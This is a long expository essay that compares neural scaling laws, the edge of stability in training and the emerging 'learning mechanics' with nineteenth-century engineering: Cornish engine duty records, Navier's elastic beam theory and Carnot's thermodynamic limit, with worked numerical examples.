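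Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their own model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

- size penalty: 406.4 ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083
- data penalty: 410.7 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163
- predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

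A model that gave every correct token a probability of about 14% would have a loss of 1.94. The constants apply only to similar text tokenized in the same way, because the type of text and the tokenization both affect how hard the next token is to predict.

### From Hestness to Hoffmann

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error fell with more training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The error followed a power law in all four, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same percentage. The exponents ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. Halving the error takes about 7 times as much data at an exponent of 0.35, but about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. Better architectures lowered the whole curve without making it noticeably steeper.

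In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI extended this to model size and compute. They concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to train a larger network rather than to train on more text. By their estimates, a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a network about 29 times as large on only about 3.5 times as much text. They also noted that their laws would contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, and so would have to break down by then.

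Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times the compute means roughly 10 times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and performed better on nearly every benchmark. Chinchilla also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison was not perfectly clean, but it was strong evidence that developers had been making their networks too large for their data.

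Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training. Kaplan's group had taken some of its measurements partway through long runs, when the rate was still high and the loss therefore worse than in a run designed to stop there. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed the disagreement with three corrections. It counted the compute used by the last layer, shortened an opening phase of training that was too long for small models, and tuned the training algorithm separately for each size. Lowering the learning rate was not essential to removing the disagreement. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of the gap to Kaplan's decision to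 leave the embedding layer out of the parameter count.

These explanations overlap, because the embedding and last layers make up a much larger share of a small network than of a big one. Leaving them out distorts the results for small models, which changes the slope of the fitted line, and the error grows as the line extends to larger models. The bushel was a similar weakness in the Cornish records, because several early commentators took it to weigh 84 pounds when a bushel of Welsh coal weighed more. But that mistake changed every Cornish figure by about the same proportion, so it did not affect the trend.

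### Refitting the Chinchilla constants

Hoffmann's constants also needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the same formula to data recovered from a published graph and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original constants fitted the recovered data poorly, and justifying their small stated uncertainty would have taken more than 600,000 training runs. The original fitting program had apparently stopped before it reached the best fit.

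The two sets of constants look very different, especially B. The table compares what they predict.

| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss of Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Loss with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| Lowest possible loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Best size for Chinchilla's compute | 32 billion parameters | 73 billion parameters |

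The two formulas' predictions for Chinchilla and Gopher differ by less than 2%, because a change in one constant largely offsets a change in another. For the run in the third row, which has about 200 times Chinchilla's compute, the original formula predicts a loss that is impossible under the refitted one. A close fit to existing models is therefore weak evidence for the value of E, since no run has a loss near it.

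Even a 2% error matters, because Chinchilla's predicted loss is lower than Gopher's by only 0.06 with the original constants and 0.03 with the refitted ones, or between 1% and 3% of the loss. A formula can be accurate enough to forecast the loss of a run but too inaccurate to choose between two designs.

The last row of the table shows the problem most clearly. At a fixed compute budget, a network with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% less text. That cuts the size penalty by a% and raises the data penalty by b%. The best split is where these effects cancel, so that a × size penalty = b × data penalty. For Chinchilla, the refitted constants give 0.028 on both sides, so its size was about right. The original constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which suggests a much smaller network and more text. Keeping more decimal places in the original exponents is enough to raise the best size from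 32 billion parameters to about 41 billion.

### How well the laws predict large runs

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most famous successful forecast, in which a curve fitted to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute reportedly predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used training runs of up to 10²² operations to choose the size of a model that would need 3.8 × 10²⁵. The fit suggested 402 billion parameters, and Meta built a model with 405 billion. This shows how much developers trust such laws, but it does not show that Meta chose the best size, because Meta did not train a model of another size with the same amount of compute.

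Broader comparisons suggest that forecasts are good for models moderately larger than those used to fit them, but depend on which models are used. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected data on 485 published models and found that predictions were generally most accurate when they came from models close in size to the target. Two runs with identical settings but different random starting weights can end with noticeably different losses, so several small models sometimes give a better forecast than one larger model.

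The formula may also be slightly wrong. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Farseer*, trained about 1,000 language models and fitted a more flexible law, in which the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the network. They report that the Chinchilla formula's extrapolation errors were several times as large as their law's. The extra flexibility is plausible, since nothing in the standard formula justifies adding the two penalties, but a more flexible law also needs more data to fit.

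Changing the training text changes a scaling law's constants, and therefore the best model size it predicts. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compared three datasets. With 100 times the compute, the best model size (which DeepSeek measured by the arithmetic per token) grew about 8-fold on its early data and about 14-fold on a cleaner public dataset. DeepSeek suggests that better text justifies larger networks. A developer who improves the data between the small runs and the large one is therefore using a law fitted to different data.

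Architecture seems to affect the height of the curve more than its slope, as Hestness found, though a new family of models still needs its own measurements. Formulas that predict task scores transfer less reliably to new families. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, their errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on repeat runs of familiar ones, even though the researchers supplied the true loss.

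Published records often lack the detail needed to separate these effects. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out information needed to reproduce the fit. The Leans were more thorough, printing each duty figure with the measurements behind it.

### What a fitted law allows

Simon and colleagues place neural scaling laws alongside Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases, which also summarised measurements. A developer can use an exponent of 0.34 without knowing why it has that value, and a separate line of research tries to derive such exponents.

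The safest use of a fitted law is interpolation, or predicting between measured cases. If models of 1 billion and 10 billion parameters lie on a smooth curve, a model of 3 billion trained in the same way will very probably lie on it too. Using the law to divide compute between parameters and training text is nearly as safe, because a moderate error in the split raises the loss only slightly. At Chinchilla's compute, the refitted formula predicts that a 40-billion-parameter network would have a loss only about 0.004 higher than a network of the best size.

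Users can also detect faults by checking performance against a fitted law. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* reports that one large Cornish mine measured duty every day because a sudden fall could reveal a blocked boiler flue weeks before the monthly figures did. Similarly, if a training run's loss drifts above its predicted curve, there may be a fault in its data or software, and the developer can stop the run before spending the rest of the budget.

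Extrapolation is riskier, as the Cornish records show. The Leans noticed that duty rose with engine size until the cylinder was about 80 inches across, and then fell. An engineer with figures only for smaller engines could reasonably have ordered a 100-inch cylinder. Sims later recommended 85 inches, and two engines for any mine that needed more power. Developers can reduce this risk by extending a scaling law in stages and refitting it after each larger run, but a smooth curve at small sizes does not rule out a bend at larger ones.

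A fitted law can also stop applying when the machine's job changes. Cotton mills needed smooth, continuous rotation, which the jerky Cornish stroke could not provide. The mill engines that Benjamin Hick sold in the early 1840s used high-pressure steam in two cylinders and achieved a duty equivalent to about 37 million, well below the Cornish average of over 50 million. They still burned far less coal than the low-pressure engines they competed with. The Cornish records were therefore a correct guide to the direction of improvement, but a mill owner who budgeted for Cornish duty would have bought too little coal.

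Finally, a fitted law describes only the quantity that was recorded. Duty did not account for repairs, and by the middle of the century Cornish engineers were accepting lower duty because extreme expansion shook the engines and pumps until they broke. One local newspaper put the sensible limit at about 70 million. The Chinchilla formula likewise leaves out the compute needed to run a model after training. A smaller network needs less compute each time someone uses it, so Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as many tokens per parameter as would have made the best use of its training compute.

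## Calculating from measured properties: the elastic theory of structures

The Cornish records could help an engineer build another engine of the same general kind, but not a new kind. Timber builders had the same problem, because they couldn't reliably predict from a test on one beam how a beam of another shape would behave. The elastic theory of structures solved this by letting engineers use a material's measured stiffness and strength to calculate how a beam of any shape will bend and roughly when it will break. Researchers have recently begun to calculate parts of neural network training in a similar way, from measured properties of the text and from the settings of the training algorithm.

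### Galileo's beam

Galileo's argument about enlarging structures used only ratios, but he also tried to calculate breaking loads. He assumed that a beam sticking out of a wall with a weight at its free end breaks by turning about its lower edge, and that the material pulls equally hard over the whole cross-section until it all breaks at once. If the beam has width b and depth h, and the material breaks at a stress σ, the total pull is σbh. This pull acts at an average height of h/2 above the pivot, so the beam can resist a bending moment of σbh²/2.

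In a real beam of this kind, only the upper half is in tension, and the lower half is in compression. The stress falls steadily from σ at the top to zero at mid-depth, so the upper half pulls with a force of σbh/4. The lower half pushes back with an equal force, and the two forces act two thirds of the depth apart. Together they can resist a moment of σbh²/6, a third of Galileo's figure.

As Tardini points out in *Evaluating the Load-Bearing Capacity of Wood Elements in Early 19th-Century France*, Galileo's rule used the right quantities and was wrong only in its multiplier. The error didn't affect comparisons between beams of different sizes, but a builder who measured the strength of wood by pulling a rod apart, and put that number into the rule, would have expected a beam to carry three times the load it actually could.

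### From Hooke to Navier

Calculating how stress varies across a beam requires knowing how the material responds to force. In 1678 Robert Hooke published the finding that a spring, a wire or a strip of wood stretches in proportion to the force on it. The Bernoullis and Leonhard Euler worked out the curve of a bent elastic strip, and in 1773 Charles-Augustin Coulomb balanced the pull on one side of a beam's cross-section against the push on the other. According to Charlton's *Innovation in Structural Theory in the Nineteenth Century* (1987), the elastic theory of bending was in place by 1800.

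French builders made little use of it. Tardini describes a 1793 manuscript whose author calculated the strength of a beam 15 feet long, 12 inches wide and 30 inches deep from a test piece 2 inches square. The test piece stuck out 7 feet 8 inches from its support, and the author took its safe load as 22 pounds. The larger beam had 1,350 times the width × depth², so he multiplied 22 by 1,350 to get 29,700 pounds. Accounting for the different lengths and supports would have doubled this answer. In 1804 Jean-Henri Hassenfratz published twenty tables of strengths for oak beams, but he still believed that a beam resting on two supports breaks under the same load as a beam half as long held at one end. The beam on two supports actually carries twice as much.

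Claude-Louis Navier, who taught at the state school for bridge and road engineers in Paris, turned the theory into something a working engineer could use. His lecture notes circulated among students from 1819 and appeared in print in 1826. The method goes as follows:

1. Assume that a flat slice across the beam stays flat as the beam bends. The stretch then grows in proportion to the distance from a neutral line, where there is none.
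2. Multiply the stretch by the material's stiffness, E, to get the stress.
3. Balance the total pull against the total push. This puts the neutral line through the centre of area of the cross-section.
4. Set the turning effect of these stresses equal to the bending moment M from the load. The curvature of the beam is then M ÷ (E × I).

I depends only on the shape of the cross-section, and for a rectangle it is bh³/12. The formula therefore has separate terms for the load (M), the material (E) and the shape (I). An engineer can find E by hanging a weight on one bar and measuring its sag, find the strength by breaking a few bars, and calculate I for any other shape from its geometry.

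Navier took most of his measurements from other people's experiments. For design he allowed only a tenth of the breaking stress, which for wood came to about 6 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²). Jean-Baptiste Rondelet had recommended the same fraction in 1802, telling builders to strike the last digit off the breaking loads in his tables.

### A beam and a column

A wooden beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep rests on supports 4 metres apart and carries a load of 5 kilonewtons (about half a tonne) at its middle.

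- bending moment: load × span ÷ 4 = 5 kilonewton-metres
- shape: bh²/6 = 100 × 200² ÷ 6 = 666,667 mm³
- highest stress: 5,000,000 ÷ 666,667 = 7.5 N/mm² (7.5 megapascals)

The beam would not break, since Navier's figure implies a breaking stress of around 60 N/mm², but its stress of 7.5 N/mm² exceeds his limit of 6. A depth of 224 mm would satisfy the limit. The sag is load × span³ ÷ (48 × E × I), or 10 mm if the stiffness E is 10,000 N/mm², a typical value for wood. Laying the same timber on its side doubles the stress to 15 N/mm² and increases the sag to 40 mm. An engineer can calculate all this without testing a beam of that size.

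The same two quantities, E and I, also determine when a slender column bows sideways and collapses, which engineers call buckling. Euler published the formula in 1744. For a column of length L whose ends are free to turn,

buckling load = π² × E × I ÷ L²

The 4-metre timber, stood on end as a column, buckles in its thinner direction, where I is 16.7 million mm⁴, under a load of about 103 kilonewtons. If the wood crushes at 30 N/mm², crushing it would take 600 kilonewtons, about six times as much. The buckling formula does not include strength, so a stronger wood of the same stiffness would buckle at the same load. The formula overestimates the load that a short column can carry. For a 1-metre length of the same timber it gives over 1,600 kilonewtons, but the wood would crush at 600.

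### The Invalides bridge

In 1821 the head of the French bridge and road service sent Navier to Britain to study suspension bridges, whose decks hang from iron chains. *Navier and the Introduction of Suspension Bridges in France* (Picon, 1988) describes the report Navier published in 1823. Navier calculated the pull in the chains and the vibrations a passing carriage would cause. He found that long, heavy bridges vibrate less, and concluded that a single span could reach almost 500 metres, at a time when the widest stone arches reached about 60. He required chains with a breaking stress more than three times the highest stress they would bear.

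Navier then designed a bridge over the Seine opposite the Invalides in Paris, with chains hung between columns 170 metres apart. The deck was to weigh nearly 600 tonnes. The columns were about 15 metres high, so the chains could sag by at most 15 metres. At that sag, the weight of the deck alone would pull on each bank with a horizontal force of about 850 tonnes (600 × 170 ÷ (8 × 15)).

The foundations moved slightly during construction. On the night of 6 September 1826, just after workers had put the chains in place, a water pipe burst and flooded the site. The movement got worse, and the builders had to take the chains down. They could have repaired all the damage, but the city council had come to dislike the idea of Egyptian-style columns in front of the Invalides and cancelled the bridge.

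The accident did not contradict Navier's formula for the chains. The formula assumes that the ends of the chains are fixed, but whether they stay fixed depends on soil, water and masonry, which Navier's theory did not cover. His other omissions were unrelated to the site. Marc Brunel, an engineer in London, complained that Navier had ignored the expansion of the metal and made the whole structure too heavy. Navier had also left out the stiffness of the deck, which later theorists considered important.

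The Seguin brothers, entrepreneurs from Annonay who took a more practical approach, had finished France's first suspension bridge at Tournon the year before. They had visited the main ironworks in Burgundy before building it, and Picon thinks Navier lacked this knowledge of industry. Jules Seguin himself praised Navier's mathematics, so the brothers' success does not show that theory was useless. But Navier had calculated only one part of his bridge very well, and the project depended on every part.

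### When calculation became ordinary

The first documented French use of Navier's bending theory on a bridge was in 1841, after a flood destroyed part of a bridge at Vaudreuil. Engineers replaced it with a temporary wooden span of 17 metres, choosing the dimensions by experience and then checking them with the theory. The load produced a bending moment of 749 kilonewton-metres, and the bridge could resist 1,343. Tardini finds the check formally correct, but the engineers did not calculate the sag or check the diagonal timbers that joined the top of the bridge to the bottom. After six days in service the bridge had sagged by about 8 cm, and six weeks later the sag had doubled. The engineers stiffened the bridge with extra diagonals.

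In Britain the theory spread through a textbook that Henry Moseley published in 1843, just as railway companies began to need large iron bridges. Robert Stephenson's assistants used the theory for the Britannia Bridge over the Menai Strait, a wrought-iron tube with spans of 230, 460, 460 and 230 feet. A separate tube on each span would have bent most at its middle and could not have carried its own weight. The builders used jacks to tilt the tubes before riveting them together over the towers, so that the finished tube bent equally at the towers and at mid-span, as Charlton explains. In a span with equal bending at both ends, this halves the highest bending moment compared with a separate tube. Nobody could have chosen the right tilt by rule of thumb, because no similar bridge existed.

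Calculation therefore became ordinary practice during the second half of the nineteenth century, first for railway bridges. This agrees with Kurrer's *The History of the Theory of Structures* (2018), which describes design before 1825 as still largely empirical and dates the formation of the discipline to 1825–1900. Navier's lectures also contained a general method for frameworks with more bars than they need to stand up. According to Charlton, few engineers recognised its value for over a century, and it came into wide use only when computers could do the arithmetic.

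### Predicting a scaling exponent from text

To repeat Navier's step in deep learning, a researcher would measure a property of the training text and calculate from it how a network will learn. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this for one exponent, which determines how fast loss falls as the amount of training text grows. This is the fitted exponent b in the Chinchilla formula.

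The argument depends on how far back in a text words are still useful to a model. A word such as "dog" makes "bark" more likely in the text that follows, but the effect fades with distance.

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to 1/n^β. A large β means that it fades quickly.
2. A model has to learn these correlations from a limited sample. In a text of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D.
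3. The model can use a token only if its real correlation is stronger than this noise. The two are equal at a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)), which is therefore how far back the model can look.
4. Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that remains, above a floor that no amount of context removes, shrinks in proportion to 1/n^γ.
5. Putting the distance from step 3 into step 4 gives an excess loss proportional to 1/D^(γ/(2β)).

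The predicted exponent is thus γ/(2β), with nothing left to adjust. Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (fall in uncertainty with context) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (fading of correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
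| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Cut in excess loss from doubling the text | 12% | 9% |

They then trained networks on different amounts of each text and measured the exponents. For WikiText, the 95% confidence interval overlapped the predicted range when they used all 8 data points. For TinyStories, it overlapped when they used up to 10 of the first 12. They expected the results to depart from the prediction at the largest amounts of data, because a network that reads only a fixed number of tokens at a time eventually has enough data to use all of those tokens.

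A second test is harder to pass by luck. For each n, the theory also predicts how the loss falls when the model can see exactly n earlier tokens. The unscaled curves looked quite different, but they fell roughly onto a single curve after rescaling by n^γ and n^(2β). For most of the models, the match got visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its measured range.

Step 5 implicitly assumes that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within its reach, so that its reach is the limit. Measurements with up to 12 tokens of context support this assumption for the networks tested. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks, so the exponent does depend on having a suitable architecture.

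Measuring γ also differs from testing a bar of iron. β comes from counting pairs of tokens, but there are far too many possible contexts to count, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. A developer would therefore have to train some networks before predicting the exponent for others. Navier similarly got the stiffness of wood by bending beams, and his measurement was useful because the same number held for other beams. Several architectures, including some of a quite different design, gave consistent values of γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text rather than of the network.

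The result applies when the only limit is the amount of text, but developers of large models usually have to ration text, model size and compute. The networks were small and could use only a few tens of tokens of context. Leading models process 100,000 or more tokens at a time and train on trillions, and in WikiText the correlations already follow a different law beyond about 32 tokens. The theory also predicts only the exponent, so developers still have to fit the multiplier and the floor to calculate the loss. Galileo similarly knew how a beam's strength varied with its width, depth and length, but had the wrong multiplier.

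### The edge of stability

Researchers can calculate one threshold in training from the learning rate alone. If the loss is the height of a landscape, training is a series of steps downhill. Suppose that, in one direction, the loss is ½Sx² when the network is a distance x from the bottom of a valley. The curvature S is high in a narrow valley. The slope is Sx, so a step with learning rate η takes the network from x to (1 − ηS)x.

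With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the network overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. At a curvature of 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so the network lands a little further up the opposite side every time, and after 50 steps it is 117 times as far from the bottom as it was at the start. The network moves away from the bottom like this whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 200 in this example.

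Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training reaches this threshold without failing, contrary to what one would expect. They tracked the sharpness, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. With extremely small steps it kept rising, in one image-recognition network from 6.3 to over 2,200. At ordinary learning rates it rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while the loss jumped up and down from step to step but fell over the long run.

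Two further experiments support the calculated value. In the first, the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped near the new threshold of 300. In the second, they added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The same kind of calculation gives a different threshold for training with momentum (3.8/η for one common version and setting), and the sharpness levelled off at that value.

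Training avoids diverging because the curvature varies from place to place. As the network swings from side to side across a valley, the slopes it meets do not quite cancel, and on average they push it towards wider parts of the valley. The push gets stronger as the swings grow, until the sharpness drops below 2/η. The swings then die down, and the sharpness starts to rise again. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) averages out the swings and derives an equation for the remaining smooth path, called the central flow. This equation closely predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures.

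Their derivation was informal, and others have since worked on its foundations. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies conditions under which training formally approaches the central flow. *Edge Flow* (2026) allows for the time the swings take to grow and shrink, and so reproduces the sharpness's initial overshoot of the threshold. It also reproduces part of the small amount by which the sharpness settles above 2/η when several directions reach the threshold together.

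The threshold resembles Euler's buckling load, because both mark the point at which a small disturbance starts to grow. But engineers use Euler's formula to keep a column well below that point, whereas networks spend much of their training at it. A developer also can't use 2/η to predict how soon the sharpness will reach that value or how good the finished network will be, and nobody has fully explained why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

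The experiments also used the whole training set for every step. Developers normally use a small random batch, and the sharpness then does not settle at any fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size still strongly influence it.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see results like these as the beginnings of learning mechanics. The name comes from an analogy with physics, in which forces move objects through space. In training, the slope of the loss moves a network through the space of possible parameters. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

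1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. If they remove the nonlinear functions, for example, the network learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.
2. Very large networks become simpler to describe in the limit of infinite size. Depending on how the developer scales the output, an infinitely wide network either barely changes its internal representations or learns new ones. Simon and colleagues compare this to a metal that springs back from a small force but deforms permanently under a large one.
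3. Some overall quantities follow simple laws, such as neural scaling laws and the edge of stability.
4. Researchers can separate the effects of different settings. Maximal update parametrisation does this for width and learning rate. Another rule is that doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, while halving the number of steps, leaves training nearly unchanged.
5. Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with quite different architectures, trained on the same pictures, produce almost identical images from the same random noise.

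Most of the exact solutions are for networks that nobody would use in practice, and most of the laws about real networks have not been fully explained. The edge of stability is the most encouraging case, because researchers observed it, then explained it, and then used the explanation to predict the course of training.

Simon and colleagues choose to study aggregate quantities. Loss averages over many examples, and sharpness is a single number for a network with millions of parameters, much as pressure summarises the motion of molecules in a gas. They also prefer average-case predictions to worst-case bounds. Older learning theory produced such bounds for simple systems, but neural networks perform better than those bounds can explain. The preference makes sense for predicting loss, though critics doubt that averages can support claims about safety.

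They also want the theory to start from first principles, with testable predictions and stated limits. Cagnetta and colleagues do well on the last two, but they have to assume the fast learning that a complete theory would derive. Simon and colleagues say that no existing framework reliably predicts scaling exponents across realistic settings, and they describe this result as progress towards one.

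They answer the objection that what matters is how a model acts by comparing learning mechanics to physics, research into a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They acknowledge that learning mechanics is the furthest of the three from questions such as whether a model will deceive its users. Tice and colleagues showed that training text can greatly change how often models make misaligned choices, but they had to train the models and count those choices. Nobody has yet found a property of the text, comparable to the stiffness of wood, that can be used to calculate the rate before training.

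## A limit on every engine: how thermodynamics entered design

Navier's formulas let an engineer calculate how a particular beam will perform. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French army engineer, found a limit on how well any heat engine could perform, including engines not yet invented. Mine owners in Cornwall were still improving their engines by comparing monthly records, and Carnot complained that attempts at improvement were "directed almost by chance".

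### Carnot's question

Carnot wanted to know whether there is a limit to the work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and whether another substance, such as air or alcohol vapour, would do better than steam.

An engine needs something cold as well as something hot, since steam can't condense if everything around it is as hot as the furnace. Carnot compared heat passing from boiler to condenser with water falling over a wheel. Baracca (2023), in *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency*, traces this comparison to John Smeaton, who tested both water wheels and steam engines and found that a wheel wastes power when the water drops freely onto it. A heat engine wastes power in a similar way when heat passes from a hot object to a colder one without doing work.

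Carnot therefore imagined an engine in which this never happens. A cylinder holds some air under a piston, and the engine repeats four steps:

1. The cylinder touches the hot body. The air expands and pushes the piston, drawing in enough heat to stay at the hot body's temperature.
2. With the cylinder insulated, the air goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The cylinder touches the cold body. The piston compresses the air, which gives off heat and stays at the cold body's temperature.
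4. With the cylinder insulated again, the piston compresses the air until it is back at its original temperature and volume.

The air is hotter while it expands than while the piston compresses it, so it pushes harder on the piston during expansion, and the engine produces work overall. Engineers call an engine like this reversible because it can also run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does.

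Nobody can build the ideal engine exactly. Heat flows only across a difference in temperature, so an engine with no such difference would take forever to complete a cycle, and Baracca points out that its power would be zero. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, calls the idea internally contradictory because it requires unchanging equilibrium in an engine that has to change. Carnot addressed the problem by arguing that the difference can be as small as one likes. A builder could in principle get as close to the ideal as desired, but the engine would run very slowly.

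### Why nothing can beat a reversible engine

Suppose a reversible engine works between a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, and turns 26 of every 100 units of heat into work. An inventor offers a rival engine that gets 30 units of work from the same heat at the same temperatures. Carnot's argument against the inventor is to connect the two engines:

1. The rival takes 100 units of heat from the boiler and produces 30 units of work.
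2. The owner uses 26 of those units to drive the reversible engine backwards, which returns 100 units of heat to the boiler.
3. The boiler is now as it was at the start, and 4 units of work are left over.

Carnot accepted the caloric theory, as most scientists then did, so he assumed that an engine could move heat but not use it up. On that assumption, the condenser has also returned to its starting state, so the 4 units of work have come from nothing. Since perpetual motion is impossible, the rival engine can't exist.

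The argument also answers the question about air and alcohol. If two reversible engines use different substances, neither can beat the other, so they must be equally efficient. Only the two temperatures affect the limit. In its modern form,

highest possible efficiency = 1 − Tc ÷ Th

where Th and Tc are the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies above absolute zero, which is −273 °C. For the boiler and condenser in the example, this gives 1 − 313 ÷ 423, or 26%.

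### What survived the caloric theory

In the 1840s the Manchester physicist James Joule showed that work can create heat at a fixed rate. About 772 foot-pounds of work warms a pound of water by 1 °F. If heat and work are interchangeable, an engine that takes in 100 units of heat and does 26 units of work passes only 74 to the condenser. Carnot's proof then fails because the inventor's engine would pass 70 units to the condenser while the reversible engine, running backwards, drew 74 out of it. The 4 leftover units of work would come from heat in the condenser, so there would be no perpetual motion in the old sense.

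The German physicist Rudolf Clausius repaired the argument in 1850. In *On the Moving Force of Heat*, he kept Carnot's main principle and dropped only the addition that no heat is lost. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, independently found a similar repair. In *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat*, he admitted that Carnot's proof "utterly fails" and replaced the ban on perpetual motion with another axiom, that no engine can produce work just by cooling something below the temperature of everything around it. The inventor's pair of engines would do that. A ship with such a machine could cross the ocean on heat taken from the sea. Clausius's axiom was that heat can't pass unaided from a colder body to a hotter one. Both axioms are generalisations from experience, and Thomson showed that each implies the other.

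Thomson then used the limit to define temperature. On the absolute scale, Tc ÷ Th is the heat a perfect engine gives off divided by the heat it takes in, so the efficiency formula follows directly. Experiments were still needed to find where ordinary temperatures lie on that scale. Thomson and Joule put the freezing point of water at 273.7 degrees, close to the modern 273.15.

Carnot's published proof and numbers relied on the caloric theory, although Baracca argues that he never needed it. His rough estimate of the most work obtainable from a kilogram of carbon was about 30% more than the energy the carbon releases. The form of the limit did survive without caloric, and Carnot already had doubts about the theory in 1824. In private notes that came to light decades later, he called heat a kind of motion and estimated its equivalent in work to within about 12%.

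Thomson's early calculations had a smaller error of the same kind. In 1849, still assuming that heat was conserved, he calculated that a perfect engine with a boiler at 140 °C and a condenser at 30 °C would produce 440 foot-pounds of work from the heat that warms a pound of water by 1 °C. The record-holding Cornish engine had produced 253, or 57.5% of that. The corrected limit is about 370 foot-pounds, because heat that has become work is no longer available to produce more, so the Cornish engine had reached 68% of what was possible.

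### Rankine's three steamships

Carnot's book at first went almost unread, according to *Carnot's contribution to thermodynamics* (Klein, 1974). Émile Clapeyron, another French engineer, put its argument into equations and diagrams in 1834, and the Scottish engineer William Macquorn Rankine learned of it from him. To calculate what a real engine will do, a designer needs to know the pressure, volume and heat content of steam at each temperature, as well as the limit. The French physicist Victor Regnault measured how the pressure of steam and the heat needed to produce it vary with temperature, and the volumes could be calculated from the new theory. In 1850 Rankine also used the theory to predict that air needs about 0.24 times as much heat as water for the same rise in temperature, and in 1853 Regnault measured 0.238.

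Rankine, in *On the Thermo-Dynamic Theory of Steam-Engines with Dry Saturated Steam* (1859), turned all this into a method for engines whose cylinders stay warm enough to keep the steam dry. For the paddle steamer *Admiral*, the simpler version of the calculation runs as follows:

1. Steam enters the cylinder at 34 psi, and the valve shuts after a fifth of the stroke.
2. As the steam expands, its pressure falls in proportion to 1 ÷ volume^(17/16). The average over the whole stroke is 0.505 of the starting pressure, or 17.2 psi.
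3. The spent steam on the other side of the piston pushes back at 4 psi, which leaves 13.2 psi. Multiplying this by the area of the piston and the distance it travels gives the work.
4. The heat supplied, expressed as a pressure in the same way, is 15.5 × 34 ÷ 5, or 105.4 psi. The efficiency of the steam is 13.2 ÷ 105.4, or 12.5%.

Rankine fitted the exponent 17/16 by trial. He checked the shortcut for pressures of 30 to 120 psi and for steam expanding to between 4 and 16 times its original volume, and recommended the exact formulas for anything well outside those ranges.

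Rankine compared the calculated pressures with measurements from three working ships. *Supplement to Mr. Macquorn Rankine's Paper* lists the ships' names and coal consumption. The table uses the exact formulas for the first two ships and the shortcut for the *Callao*. The last column applies Carnot's formula to the temperatures of the incoming and outgoing steam, calculated from its pressures.

| Ship | Calculated average pressure (psi) | Measured (psi) | Coal per horsepower per hour (lb) | Calculated efficiency of steam | Carnot's limit |
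|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Admiral* | 13.03 | 13.10 | 2.97 | 12.3% | 15% |
| *Thetis* | 21.15 | 21.0 | 1.02 | 19.2% | 23% |
| *Callao* | 12.35 | 12.2 | 2.67 | 14.0% | 16% |
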